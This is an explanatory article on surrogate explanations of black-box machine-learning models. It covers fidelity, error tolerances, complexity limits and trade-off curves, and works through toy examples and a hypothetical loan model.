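# Global and local surrogate explanations of black-box models: definitions, error tolerances and complexity limits

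## What is a surrogate explanation?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one closely enough, over a stated set of inputs, that a person can read the simple model instead. The technique belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, a field of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by them. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers might have a surrogate made of six if-then rules. The hope is that someone who reads the rules will know roughly what the network will do.

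The complicated model is usually called a black box. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function f whose internals are inaccessible, so an analyst can only feed in an input x and observe the output f(x). Sometimes the internals are secret, as when a firm sells predictions but does not release the model. Often the analyst could inspect them but would learn little. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the reasons for neural networks: they have hundreds or thousands of parameters (today's have far more), the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and a concept that is meaningful to a human may be spread across many internal units.

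Anyone who can query the black box can build a surrogate. They choose a set of inputs, which may be the black box's training data or new examples, run the black box on them, and fit a simple model to the resulting input-output pairs. The fitting does not use the true answers to the original problem. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, for example, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on people's preferences among recipes, then fitted logical rules to the networks' predictions rather than to the people's own choices. The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts it on this point with pruning, which shrinks a model but leaves it the same kind of model.

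Surrogates are often linear models or decision trees. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The size and sign of a weight show how much, and in which direction, the feature moves the output. For a yes-or-no output, the model compares the sum with a cutoff. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as "is income below €25,000?". Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a tree with five leaves has five rules.

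### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is a surrogate's agreement with the black box, while accuracy is a model's agreement with the truth. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured both on the same held-out cases in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. On a heart-disease data set of 303 examples, their neural networks classified 84.5 percent of cases correctly, and the decision trees fitted to those networks classified 81.8 percent correctly. The trees' fidelity was higher, since they gave the same classification as the networks 94.1 percent of the time.

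If the diagnosis is a yes or no, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 5.9 percent of cases, and the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate, so the network alone must have been right on about 4.3 percent of cases and the tree alone on about 1.6 percent. The accuracies of a surrogate and its black box can therefore never differ by more than the rate at which the two disagree.

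Similar accuracy, though, does not imply high fidelity, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. On a set of DNA sequences, Craven and Shavlik's networks were 90.6 percent accurate and their trees 87.6 percent. But the trees agreed with the networks on only 85.7 percent of the sequences, less often than they matched the correct labels.

A surrogate can also copy a bad model perfectly. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant over sixty and approves everyone else. A tree with two leaves reproduces it exactly, with fidelity of 100 percent, however many of the refused applicants would have repaid. For an auditor this is the whole attraction, since a surrogate that quietly corrected the black box's mistakes would hide them. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for turning neural networks into lists of rules, accordingly comes with a separate fidelity score for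 the test cases that the network gets wrong. (The word has no settled sign. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss, so that lower is better; most of the literature uses it the other way round.)

### Three choices, with a loan as the example

Imagine a bank that scores loan applications with a neural network. The network takes twenty facts about an applicant, such as income, outstanding debt and years in the current job, and returns a probability of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent. As Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, observe, hardly anyone whose loan goes through will ask for a detailed explanation, but a refused applicant has good use for the reasons. Before an analyst can supply any, someone has to settle where the surrogate must imitate the network, what counts as a bad imitation, and what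 counts as simple. (The figures that follow are invented.)

Where it must imitate the network is the choice of region. Say the analyst takes 10,000 past applications, runs them through the network and fits a tree with three leaves:

- if debt exceeds half of yearly income, refuse;
- otherwise, if the applicant has been in the job for less than a year, refuse;
- otherwise, approve.

The tree matches the network's outcome on 9,100 of the applications. It is a global explanation because it is meant to hold across all the inputs that matter for the task, in this case all applications to this bank. It would suit a regulator who wants to know the bank's general practice.

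The tree is less useful to a self-employed applicant with modest debt and six years in her trade, whom the bank refused because the network put her probability of default at 24 percent. The tree would have approved her, so she is one of the 900 mismatches. To explain her result, the analyst makes 2,000 copies of her application with small changes, such as slightly more income or slightly less debt, queries the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Among these copies, each extra €1,000 of debt adds about three percentage points to the predicted probability of default. This is a local explanation, meant to hold only near a single input, so it gives no information about a salaried applicant with four times her income. By this estimate, paying off €2,000 would bring her to about 18 percent, under the bank's limit, which the analyst can check with one more query to the network.

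Global and local surrogates can disagree without either being wrong. In a loan example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income alone may be enough to explain the decision on one applicant, whatever her age, but explain the model as a whole poorly if other decisions depend on combinations of features. A global surrogate, by contrast, may hide differences in how the black box treats groups of inputs, a risk that *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) highlights. A surrogate can also cover a group between these extremes, such as all self-employed applicants. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat global and local as two ends of a scale they call coverage.

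The error measure defines how closely a surrogate imitates the network. The analyst could count the applications on which the two models reach opposite decisions, or average the gap between their probabilities, and these measures can rank surrogates differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) reports a customer for whom the black box gave a default probability of 1 and a local surrogate gave 0.99. This is an error of 0.01 in probability, but the decision is the same. At our bank, a surrogate that returns 19 percent where the network returns 21 has an error of only 0.02 in probability, but it turns a refusal into an approval. A bank that cares about decisions could reasonably prefer a different surrogate from a statistician who cares about probabilities.

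The complexity measure is a number that represents how hard the surrogate is to read. For a tree, it might be the number of leaves or the depth (the longest chain of questions). For a linear model, it might be the number of nonzero weights. These numbers only approximate readability, which nobody can measure directly, and they can miss things that matter. For example, a tree with three leaves is hard to understand if its questions concern quantities the applicant has never heard of. Still, some limit on complexity is necessary. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

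The black box does not determine any of the three choices. Two analysts with the same network and applicant can choose differently and produce different explanations without either making a mistake. The choices also involve trade-offs. On a fixed region, lowering the complexity limit never reduces the error of the best available surrogate and usually raises it. Shrinking the region tends to bring the error back down.

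### Other things called surrogates

Engineers also use the word "surrogate", but for a different purpose. Simulating the air flow around a wing can take hours, and a designer may want to test thousands of variants, so they train a fast model on a limited number of simulation runs and use it instead. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish these emulators from the simplified, readable proxies used in explainable machine learning. An emulator has to be fast and precise, but it may be as opaque as the simulation it replaces, or more so. Palar and colleagues survey ways of explaining emulators, so in their work the emulator is the black box.

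The term "surrogate" has a newer use in research on language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one, whose internals they can inspect. This surrogate is accessible but not simple, and its developers did not necessarily train it to match the closed model's outputs.

### From rule extraction to local surrogates

Surrogate explanations began as "rule extraction" from neural networks. One of the first methods, by Saito and Nakano in 1988, searched through possible if-then rules and tested them against the network. By the mid-1990s there was a small literature, including Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Craven's thesis from this period defined the task much as people would today, as producing a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's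 predictive behaviour. He illustrated it with a network of five yes-or-no inputs whose behaviour three rules reproduce exactly. Exact rules always exist when the number of possible inputs is finite, but a larger network may need a great many of them. Many early methods took the network apart and wrote rules for each internal unit. Craven called these methods "local" and those that describe the network as a whole "global", but both words have since changed meaning. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying the network, so it needs no access to the internals. Such black-box methods used to be called "pedagogical" (*A Survey of Neural Trees*, 2022). Surrogates in today's local sense became widespread after 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction.

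### Two toy black boxes

With a real black box, it is hard to tell how much of a surrogate's error comes from its simplicity and how much from bad luck or poor fitting, because nobody knows the best possible surrogate. Two functions, however, are small enough to work out completely by hand.

The first example is the function f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. The surrogates are broken lines, in which each straight piece is a linear model in one variable. A surrogate's complexity is its number of pieces, m, and its error is the largest vertical gap between the broken line and the curve on the interval.

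For a single piece from a to a + h, the chord is the straight line that meets the curve at both ends. At a distance t past a, the curve has height a² + 2at + t² and the chord has height a² + 2at + ht, so the chord is too high by t(h − t). This gap is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where t = h/2 and it equals h²/4. Lowering the whole chord by half that amount makes it too low by h²/8 at the ends and too high by h²/8 in the middle, so its worst-case error is h²/8.

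No other straight line does better. For any line at all, take its errors (curve minus line) at the two ends, add them, and subtract twice the error in the middle. The line's own heights cancel out of this sum, because a straight line's height at the midpoint is the average of its heights at the ends. What remains comes from the curve:

a² + (a + h)² − 2(a + h/2)² = h²/2.

If every error is at most E in size, the sum is at most 4E. So 4E is at least h²/2, and E is at least h²/8.

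With m equal pieces, each has length h = 1/m, and the smallest possible worst-case error is

1/(8m²).

Pieces of unequal length cannot improve on this, since at least one of them would be longer than 1/m. One piece, the line x − 1/8, leaves an error of 0.125. Two pieces leave about 0.031, four about 0.008, and ten 0.00125; doubling the number of pieces always cuts the error to a quarter. The single line has slope 1, so anyone who relies on it will conclude that the output rises at the same rate everywhere. The two-piece surrogate has slopes of 1/2 and 3/2, which show that the curve gets steeper.

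The other toy example is exclusive-or, which takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The surrogates are decision trees that test one bit at a time. Complexity is the number of leaves, and error is the share of the four inputs for which the tree and the function give different outputs.

No linear model with a cutoff can reproduce a black box that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose weights u and v and a constant c gave a positive total only when the output is 1. Then u + c and v + c would both be positive, so their sum, u + v + 2c, would be positive. But c and u + v + c would each be zero or negative, so their sum, which is also u + v + 2c, could not be positive.

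A tree can match the function exactly, but only with four leaves. With one leaf, the output is constant and wrong on two of the four inputs. Splitting on the first bit gives two leaves but no improvement, because each side of the split has one input with output 0 and one with output 1. Splitting one side on the second bit adds a third leaf and gets three inputs right. Splitting the other side too makes the tree exact, but it then has one leaf for each input, so it is equivalent to the function's full table of values.

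## When does a simple model count as an explanation?

A decision tree with three leaves can compute the "or" of two bits, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1. This tree matches exclusive-or on three of the four inputs and errs only when both bits are 1. One reader might accept it as a rough explanation of exclusive-or, while another might reject it because it misses the only case in which the two functions differ. To settle this, they would have to agree on how faithful and how simple a surrogate must be.

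Many methods come without any such agreement. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of explaining a single prediction and argued that researchers had proposed solutions before defining the problem. All six methods build a local surrogate in much the same way as the bank's analyst did, but their aims differ and are often unstated. For one person in a census data set, LIME and a rival method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations of the same black-box prediction, and a practitioner would have had no way to choose between them.

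### A definition in two steps

Fossemò and colleagues give a definition that is general enough to cover most surrogates, global or local. It uses the following ingredients:

- f is the black box, a function from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y.
- The candidate class is the set of all surrogates under consideration. T stands for any one of them, and each takes the same inputs as f.
- A is the region, a non-empty part of X on which the surrogate has to imitate the black box.
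- L(T, f, A) is the error, a number that is zero or more and grows as T imitates f less well on A.
- Ω(T) is the complexity of T, also zero or more, such as its number of rules or its depth.
- ε (the relative tolerance) and κ (the complexity threshold) are two numbers that the analyst fixes in advance.

A surrogate T approximates f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε,

where T′ runs through the whole candidate class. The abbreviation "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no candidate's error falls below. If one candidate has the smallest error, the infimum is that error. If the errors get ever closer to some value without reaching it, the infimum is that value. The inequality therefore lets T be worse than the best available surrogate, but by no more than ε.

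A surrogate T explains f on A if it approximates f on A and, in addition,

Ω(T) ≤ κ.

Global and local explanations differ only in the region A. For a global explanation, A is the task-relevant region X_rel, the inputs on which people intend to use the black box. For a local explanation, A is the closed ball B_r(x\*) of all inputs x with d(x, x\*) ≤ r, where x\* is the query, r > 0 is the radius, and d is a distance between inputs that the analyst must supply. In the bank example from the previous section, X_rel would be all loan applications, and the ball might contain those within distance r of the self-employed applicant's.

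In prose, Fossemò and colleagues describe an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the black box "with high fidelity", but their inequality does not guarantee high fidelity. It compares T only with the other candidates, not with a fixed standard, so if every candidate is bad, a bad one will pass.

### Trying it on a parabola

The broken-line surrogates for x² on the interval from 0 to 1 show how far this can go. Complexity is again the number of pieces, and error is the largest gap. The best surrogate with m pieces has an error of 1/(8m²). Let ε be 0.01.

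Suppose first that the candidate class contains all broken lines, with any number of pieces. Their errors can be made arbitrarily small, so the infimum is 0, and a surrogate approximates the curve if its error is at most 0.01. With ε = 0, no surrogate would approximate it, because no finite number of pieces matches the curve exactly. Three pieces leave an error of 1/72, or about 0.0139, which is too large, while four leave 1/128, or about 0.0078. The parabola therefore has an explanation with κ = 4 but not with κ = 3.

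Now suppose the analyst's software can fit at most three pieces. The infimum rises to 0.0139 and the largest acceptable error to 0.0239. The three-piece surrogate that failed before now counts as an explanation with κ = 3, although neither the surrogate nor the curve has changed.

Suppose finally that the only candidates are constants. A constant c is wrong by c at the left end of the interval and by 1 − c at the right end, so its error is at least the larger of the two. The best choice is c = 1/2, with an error of 0.5. This flat line meets the definition even with ε = 0, because no other constant does better and it has only one piece. It therefore counts as an explanation of x², but anyone who relied on it would conclude that the output does not depend on the input. The same line would also count as an explanation of every other function whose outputs range from 0 to 1.

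Adding candidates can only lower the infimum, so it can make a passing surrogate fail but not the reverse. An analyst can therefore help a favourite surrogate pass by leaving out its better competitors, perhaps without noticing. Fossemò and colleagues use logical theories as candidates, and a setting called the language bias determines which rules are available to the learning program. Narrowing that setting may also lower the standard that the resulting theory has to meet.

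Local explanations have the same weakness. If the candidates are single straight lines, the best line on a ball of radius r around a query has an error of r²/2, by the formula h²/8 with h = 2r, provided the ball fits inside the interval. Widening the ball raises this error and the acceptable error by the same amount, so the best line passes at any such radius, and an analyst can't use the test to detect that the neighbourhood is too large for a straight line.

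### Relative and absolute tolerance

The repair is to replace the comparison with a fixed limit. Call the largest acceptable error δ, the absolute tolerance, and require

L(T, f, A) ≤ δ and Ω(T) ≤ κ.

With δ = 0.01, neither the flat line nor the three-piece surrogate counts as an explanation, but the four-piece surrogate does if κ is at least 4. These results don't depend on the other candidates. If the class contains only constants, the parabola has no explanation in that class.

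If e is the infimum of the errors in the candidate class, a relative tolerance of ε allows exactly the same errors as an absolute tolerance of e + ε. The two tolerances coincide when e is zero. This happens, for example, if the region has finitely many inputs and the candidates include decision trees of every size with questions that can tell all the inputs apart, since a large enough tree can then store every output. Fossemò and colleagues' formula ensures the fidelity that their prose describes for such a rich class, but not for a poor one. If an analyst publishes e along with ε, readers can add them to get the absolute tolerance.

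*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls e the residual risk and recommends that researchers report it. (The title refers to an experiment in which standard statistics found activity related to social emotions in a brain scan of a dead salmon.) The paper treats explanations as surrogates that a researcher picks from a class of admissible ones, so a high residual risk means no admissible explanation answers the researcher's questions well. Researchers may restrict the class, but the paper recommends that they state the restriction so that readers treat it as an assumption, not a finding. A report on the flat line would then read "best constant, with an error of 0.5".

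Relative tolerance is still useful because it limits how much fidelity can be lost for the sake of simplicity. Let e_κ be the infimum of the error over only those candidates with complexity at most κ. The difference e_κ − e is the fidelity lost by requiring a simple surrogate, and under the relative rule an explanation exists only if this difference is at most ε. When the candidates are all broken lines, a limit of three pieces raises the infimum by 0.0139.

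An analyst learns more by applying both tests than by applying either alone. If a surrogate passes the relative test but fails the absolute one, it is already within ε of the best in its class. Allowing more leaves or pieces of the same kind would help very little, so the analyst needs a different kind of surrogate or a smaller region. If the best surrogate under the complexity limit fails both tests, the limit is at least part of the problem, and relaxing it will help.

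The choice of tolerance also affects how global and local explanations relate. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true with worst-case error and an absolute tolerance, since the largest gap on part of a region cannot exceed the largest gap on the whole. It can fail with a relative tolerance. For example, if the candidates are broken lines of up to three pieces and ε is 0.01, the three-piece surrogate that explains x² on the whole interval has an error of 0.0139 at x = 0.5, the middle of its middle piece. On a ball of radius 0.1 around that point, the best three-piece candidate has an error of only about 0.0006. The largest acceptable error there is therefore about 0.0106, so the surrogate explains the function globally but not at 0.5.

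A surrogate can meet an error tolerance on average over all inputs and still exceed it near the query, even when the tolerance is absolute, because its mistakes may cluster there. The three-leaf tree for the bank matched the network on 91 percent of applications but got the self-employed applicant wrong.

### When is there anything to find?

An absolute tolerance may rule out every candidate. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) investigates when this happens for black boxes with yes-or-no outputs and decision-tree surrogates. The error is the probability that the tree and the black box disagree on an input drawn at random from some distribution, and it must be at most a fixed number, like δ here. Complexity is the depth of the tree, which may use only questions from a fixed set, such as "is feature 3 above 0.7?".

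For any black box and any reasonably simple set of questions, exactly one of three things is provably true. "Reasonably simple" here means that the questions have finite VC dimension, which limits how many ways they can divide up a set of inputs. All three cases can be illustrated with a disc in the plane, where the black box answers yes for points within distance 1 of the centre and no for all other points.

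A tree that tests only a point's height cannot distinguish the centre from a point two units to the right. Suppose the inputs are just these two points, each occurring half of the time, and the black box gives them different outputs. Every such tree, however deep, gives both points the same answer and is wrong on half of the inputs. Trees limited to height tests therefore cannot approximate this black box.

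If the tree can split the inputs along any straight line, it can enclose the disc in a polygon and make the error arbitrarily small. But no single depth limit, even one that depends on δ, is enough for every distribution. As the inputs concentrate closer to the edge of the disc, the polygon needs more sides, and the tree needs more splits.

If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disc, a single polygon with its boundary in that ring separates the yes inputs from the no inputs without error. A tree of fixed depth is then enough for every such distribution and every tolerance, though the depth depends on the width of the ring.

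According to Bressan and colleagues' theorem, if the tree depth a black box needs at each tolerance can be bounded for all distributions at once, then some constant depth is enough for all tolerances. This is surprising because one might expect some black boxes to need slowly deeper trees as the tolerance shrinks. The theorem proves only that a tree of constant depth exists. It does not supply a way to find the tree, which may be far too large for a person to read. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, whereas an analyst usually has only one. A black box like the disc with no ring around it may still have a good shallow tree for the inputs that one bank receives.

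The disc example suggests that when no surrogate passes, it may help to add better questions before allowing a bigger tree. The first question in the bank's tree was whether debt exceeds half of yearly income. A tree with only separate questions about debt and income would have to approximate that slanted boundary with a staircase, using one question for each step.

### A limit or a penalty

A definition determines which surrogates count as explanations, but an algorithm also needs a quantity to minimise. The usual approach is to fix a complexity limit and minimise the error within it. Burkart and Huber define surrogate fitting as minimising the average error within a class of interpretable models, such as trees of depth three. Their global and local versions differ only in the inputs over which they average. *Understanding surrogate explanations* gives the example of finding the most accurate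 linear model with at most k non-zero weights. This formulation is equivalent to Fossemò and colleagues' definition with ε = 0 and a candidate class that contains only simple models. It will return the flat line if the candidates are constants, because it sets no minimum fidelity.

LIME's formula combines error and complexity in a single sum. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of the prediction for an input x is

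ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ],

where g runs through a class of candidate surrogates and "argmin" picks the one with the smallest total. The symbol π_x stands for a weighting that gives inputs near x more influence on the error, so it does the job of the ball B_r(x\*) without a sharp edge. The formula contains neither a tolerance nor a complexity threshold.

The sum adds an error to a measure of complexity, such as the number of leaves, so we have to choose how much an extra leaf must reduce the error to justify adding it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* sets this threshold by multiplying the complexity term by a number λ. If λ is 0.05, an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces the error by more than 0.05.

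Fossemò and colleagues present their definition as following Ribeiro and colleagues. They read LIME as first requiring fidelity and then restricting complexity, so that the explanations are the simple models among those that nearly minimise the error. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the original method minimises error plus a penalty, and they describe their own version as an abstraction of it. But the two can give different answers. Suppose the candidates for approximating x² are all broken lines, with a penalty of 0.05 per piece. The total is 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175 for one piece, about 0.131 for two and about 0.164 for three, and it keeps rising with further pieces. Minimising the total therefore selects two pieces, with an error of 0.031. This error is more than 0.01 above the infimum, so with ε = 0.01 the two-piece surrogate is not even an approximation under the 2026 definition, and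 no choice of κ can make it an explanation.

LIME also departs from the formula in practice. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for linear models with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for all others. The infinite penalty excludes those other models, so minimizing the sum means finding the smallest error under a complexity limit. They solve this problem only approximately because the exact version is intractable. LIME thus reverses the order in the 2026 reading by applying the complexity limit first and then choosing the model with the smallest error. With a limit of three pieces and all broken lines available, the LIME rule would return the three-piece surrogate for x², whereas there is no explanation under Fossemò and colleagues' definition.

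Ribeiro and colleagues note that the best sparse linear surrogate may still be unfaithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the query. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness and showing the user the estimate, which in effect lets the user set the absolute tolerance.

The table below applies the four rules to the parabola with ε = δ = 0.01, κ = 3 and a penalty of 0.05 per piece. Each entry is the best surrogate the rule allows, with its error in brackets.

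| Rule | All broken lines | Up to three pieces | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative tolerance | none | three pieces (0.0139) | constant 1/2 (0.5) |
| Absolute tolerance | none | none | none |
| Least error under a complexity limit | three pieces (0.0139) | three pieces (0.0139) | constant 1/2 (0.5) |
| Error plus penalty | two pieces (0.031) | two pieces (0.031) | constant 1/2 (0.5) |

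Only the absolute tolerance rejects the constant. But both absolute and relative tolerances can leave a user who needs some account of the black box without one, so an analyst might sensibly minimise error under a complexity limit and then check the result against δ.

### The trade-off curve

An analyst can work out the lowest error achievable at each level of complexity instead of fixing a limit or a penalty in advance. One surrogate dominates another if it is at least as good in both error and complexity and strictly better in at least one of them. The undominated surrogates form the Pareto front, or trade-off curve. Along the front, lower error always comes with more complexity.

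For the parabola, the front contains the best surrogate for each number of pieces, since every extra piece reduces the error. The least error with m pieces is 1/(8m²), so reducing the error to δ takes at least 1/√(8δ) pieces. That means four pieces for a δ of 0.01 and twelve for 0.001. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that in general a complexity of k is enough for an error of δ exactly when k is at least the smallest complexity that achieves δ. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program.

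For exclusive-or, the best trees with one, two, three and four leaves have errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The second leaf adds complexity without reducing the error, so the tree with one leaf dominates those with two. The front therefore has points at one, three and four leaves.

A complexity limit of three selects the three-leaf tree, but no penalty does. If each leaf costs λ, the totals are

- one leaf: 0.5 + λ
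- three leaves: 0.25 + 3λ
- four leaves: 4λ.

A three-leaf tree has a lower sum than a one-leaf tree only if λ is below 0.125, and a lower sum than a four-leaf tree only if λ is above 0.25, so no λ satisfies both conditions. Minimizing the sum gives four leaves when λ is between zero and 1/6, and one leaf when λ is above 1/6. At 1/6, one and four leaves tie at about 0.67, while three leaves have 0.75. An analyst who tried every penalty would therefore never find the three-leaf tree, which has an error of 0.25.

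A graph of error against leaves shows why. A straight line from the one-leaf tree to the four-leaf tree passes through an error of about 0.17 at three leaves, and the three-leaf tree lies above it. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler up from below until it touches a point, and the ruler always touches the one-leaf or four-leaf tree before it reaches the three-leaf tree. Specialists in optimisation call such points unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes in a summary of standard methods that a weighted sum can miss them whenever the options are discrete, as trees are.

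On the parabola, the second piece reduces the error by 0.094, the third by 0.017 and the fourth by 0.006. When the reductions shrink like this, every point on the front has some penalty that selects it. For example, any λ between about 0.0061 and 0.0174 selects three pieces. With exclusive-or, the first split does not reduce the error by itself and helps only after another split. Black boxes in which features matter mainly in combination may have the same problem.

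Limiting one quantity and minimising the other can reach every point on the front. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, restate the general theorem for engineers who design structures such as bridges. If the limit is set at the value an undominated option already has, that option minimises the other quantity. If the limit is too tight, no option satisfies it, as with an error limit of 0.01 for a class of constants. The minimiser may also be needlessly complex. With a limit of two leaves, the smallest error for exclusive-or is 0.5, which a two-leaf tree and a single leaf both achieve, so the analyst also needs a rule that ties go to the simpler surrogate.

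Complexity limits and penalties can also give different solutions outside toy examples. For linear models whose complexity is the number of non-zero weights, *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) finds that on noisy data the usual squared-error penalty version probably shares no optimal solution with the constrained version, whatever the penalty weight. But under a mild condition on the shape of the penalty, the two versions have the same solutions once the weight is large enough.

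It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison so far of methods for fitting decision trees, on 109 real data sets. Some of the methods it discusses limit the depth or number of nodes, and others penalize each leaf. Tuning the size of the tree was essential for accuracy, but the choice of tuning method usually made little difference to accuracy. However, those trees predicted true labels rather than a black box's outputs, and the tuning method could still change the size of the tree. That doesn't matter to someone who wants only predictions, but an analyst fitting a surrogate is also trying to control its size.

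Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, argue for giving users a set of surrogates from the Pareto front, because there is no general answer to how much fidelity a person should trade for simplicity. They observe that methods that add error and leaf count together return only one point. Computing a front whose members are guaranteed not to be dominated by any other surrogate takes a lot of computation, so they use a weaker, local guarantee that no surrogate within a chosen margin of error and complexity dominates the one offered. If the margin is too narrow, bad surrogates can pass. For example, the useless two-leaf tree for exclusive-or passes when the margin is less than one leaf wide, because the single leaf that dominates it lies outside the margin.

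## How are error and complexity measured, and who sets the limits?

The definitions above do not specify how to measure the error L or the complexity Ω. An analyst has to choose a measure for each before a tolerance of 0.01 or a limit of four means anything.

### Measures of error

Most error measures start with a loss, a number that measures how badly the surrogate T matches the black box f on a single input x. When the outputs are labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", the loss is usually 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. When the outputs are scores, such as probabilities of default, the loss is usually the squared gap, (f(x) − T(x))². Squaring gives large gaps much more weight, so one gap of 0.5 adds as much to the total loss as 2,500 gaps of 0.01.

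The analyst then combines the losses over the region A. The average error is the expected loss on an input drawn at random from some distribution on A. For global surrogates, choosing that distribution is a separate problem. With labels, the average error is the probability that T and f disagree, so fidelity is one minus the average error. With scores, the average error is the mean squared error. Its square root, the RMSE, is easier to read because it has the same units as the scores. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) applies the same measure to partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one or two features. For a model with only two features, a plot of both can match the predictions perfectly, but a plot of one usually cannot.

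Worst-case error is the largest gap anywhere in A, so it can be defined without a distribution. It is not very informative for labels, though, because a single disagreement raises it from 0 to 1.

Worst-case error and mean squared error can pick different linear surrogates, even for x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The line x − 1/8 has the smallest worst-case error, 0.125. If all inputs are equally likely, x − 1/6 has the smallest mean squared error. The gap between the curve and a line x − c is x² − x + c, which is symmetric about the middle of the interval, so tilting the line does not help. Since x² − x averages −1/6, the mean squared error is smallest at c = 1/6, where it equals 1/30 − 1/36 = 1/180, or about 0.0056, compared with about 0.0073 for x − 1/8. But x − 1/6 is off by 0.167 at both ends of the interval. Both lines are also negative at x = 0, which x² never is.

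R² is a popular way to put the mean squared error on a common scale:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the black box's outputs).

The variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean, which is also the mean squared error of the best constant surrogate. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, the best constant has 0, and anything worse than that constant has a negative value. The flat line that passed the relative test for x² would therefore have an R² of at most 0. The variance of x² is 4/45, so the line x − 1/6 has an R² of 1 − (1/180)/(4/45) = 15/16. It accounts for about 94 percent of the variance but does not show that x² is curved.

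Nobody has established how high a surrogate's R² should be. Molnar, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a textbook that reached its third edition in 2025, says it is unclear whether 50, 80 or 99 percent, for example, would be enough to justify confidence in a surrogate. Practitioners make their own judgements, as in *Task 8*, a tutorial for the commercial software H2O Driverless AI, which fits a surrogate tree to a model of loan defaults and calls its R² of 0.84 "relatively high". The tree's RMSE is 0.08, so its typical error is about eight percentage points. If both figures come from the same data, the variance of the model's outputs is 0.08²/(1 − 0.84) = 0.04. Their standard deviation is therefore 0.2, so predicting the mean output for every applicant would give a typical error of twenty points. If a bank refused every applicant with a predicted default risk above 20 percent, errors of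 eight points could still reverse many decisions.

R² can also understate how closely a surrogate matches the black box. Suppose a black box's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and a surrogate has an RMSE of 0.01. The surrogate's R² is zero, although its typical error is only one percentage point, an eighth of the tutorial tree's. A low R² may mean that the surrogate is bad or that the black box's scores barely vary. Reporting the RMSE as well helps readers distinguish between the two.

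Researchers have not settled on one measure either. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists about thirty papers under surrogate fidelity, with measures that include accuracy, mean squared error and other distances.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 past applications came from people who had recently moved to the country and had no local credit history. A surrogate that matches the network on the other 9,900 applications but on none of these 100 has a fidelity of 99 percent, but anyone who uses it to advise a newcomer will give the wrong advice.

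A surrogate's average fidelity limits its disagreement with the black box much more tightly in large groups than in small ones. If the two disagree on a share η of all inputs, and a group makes up a share p of those inputs, the disagreement rate within the group can be as high as η/p, or 100 percent if that is smaller. The rate reaches η/p when all the disagreements fall inside the group. With 99 percent fidelity overall, the rate could be as high as 20 percent in a group that makes up 5 percent of inputs, but at most 2 percent in a group that makes up half.

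Scores behave in the same way. If the surrogate's probability is off by 0.3 for each of the 100 newcomers and exact for everyone else, the RMSE is 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in the network's scores, R² is about 0.98. The worst-case error of 0.3 does reveal the problem, but it would be the same if the surrogate failed on a single unusual application. It is also hard to measure, because testing more inputs can always turn up a larger error.

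One compromise is to list the groups that matter, measure the average error in each and limit the largest of these averages. This works only if the analyst has thought of the right groups. Poyiadzi and colleagues use a simple version that groups cases by the black box's answer. They report the true positive rate, the share of the black box's "yes" cases that the surrogate also classifies as "yes", and the true negative rate, the same measure for "no" cases.

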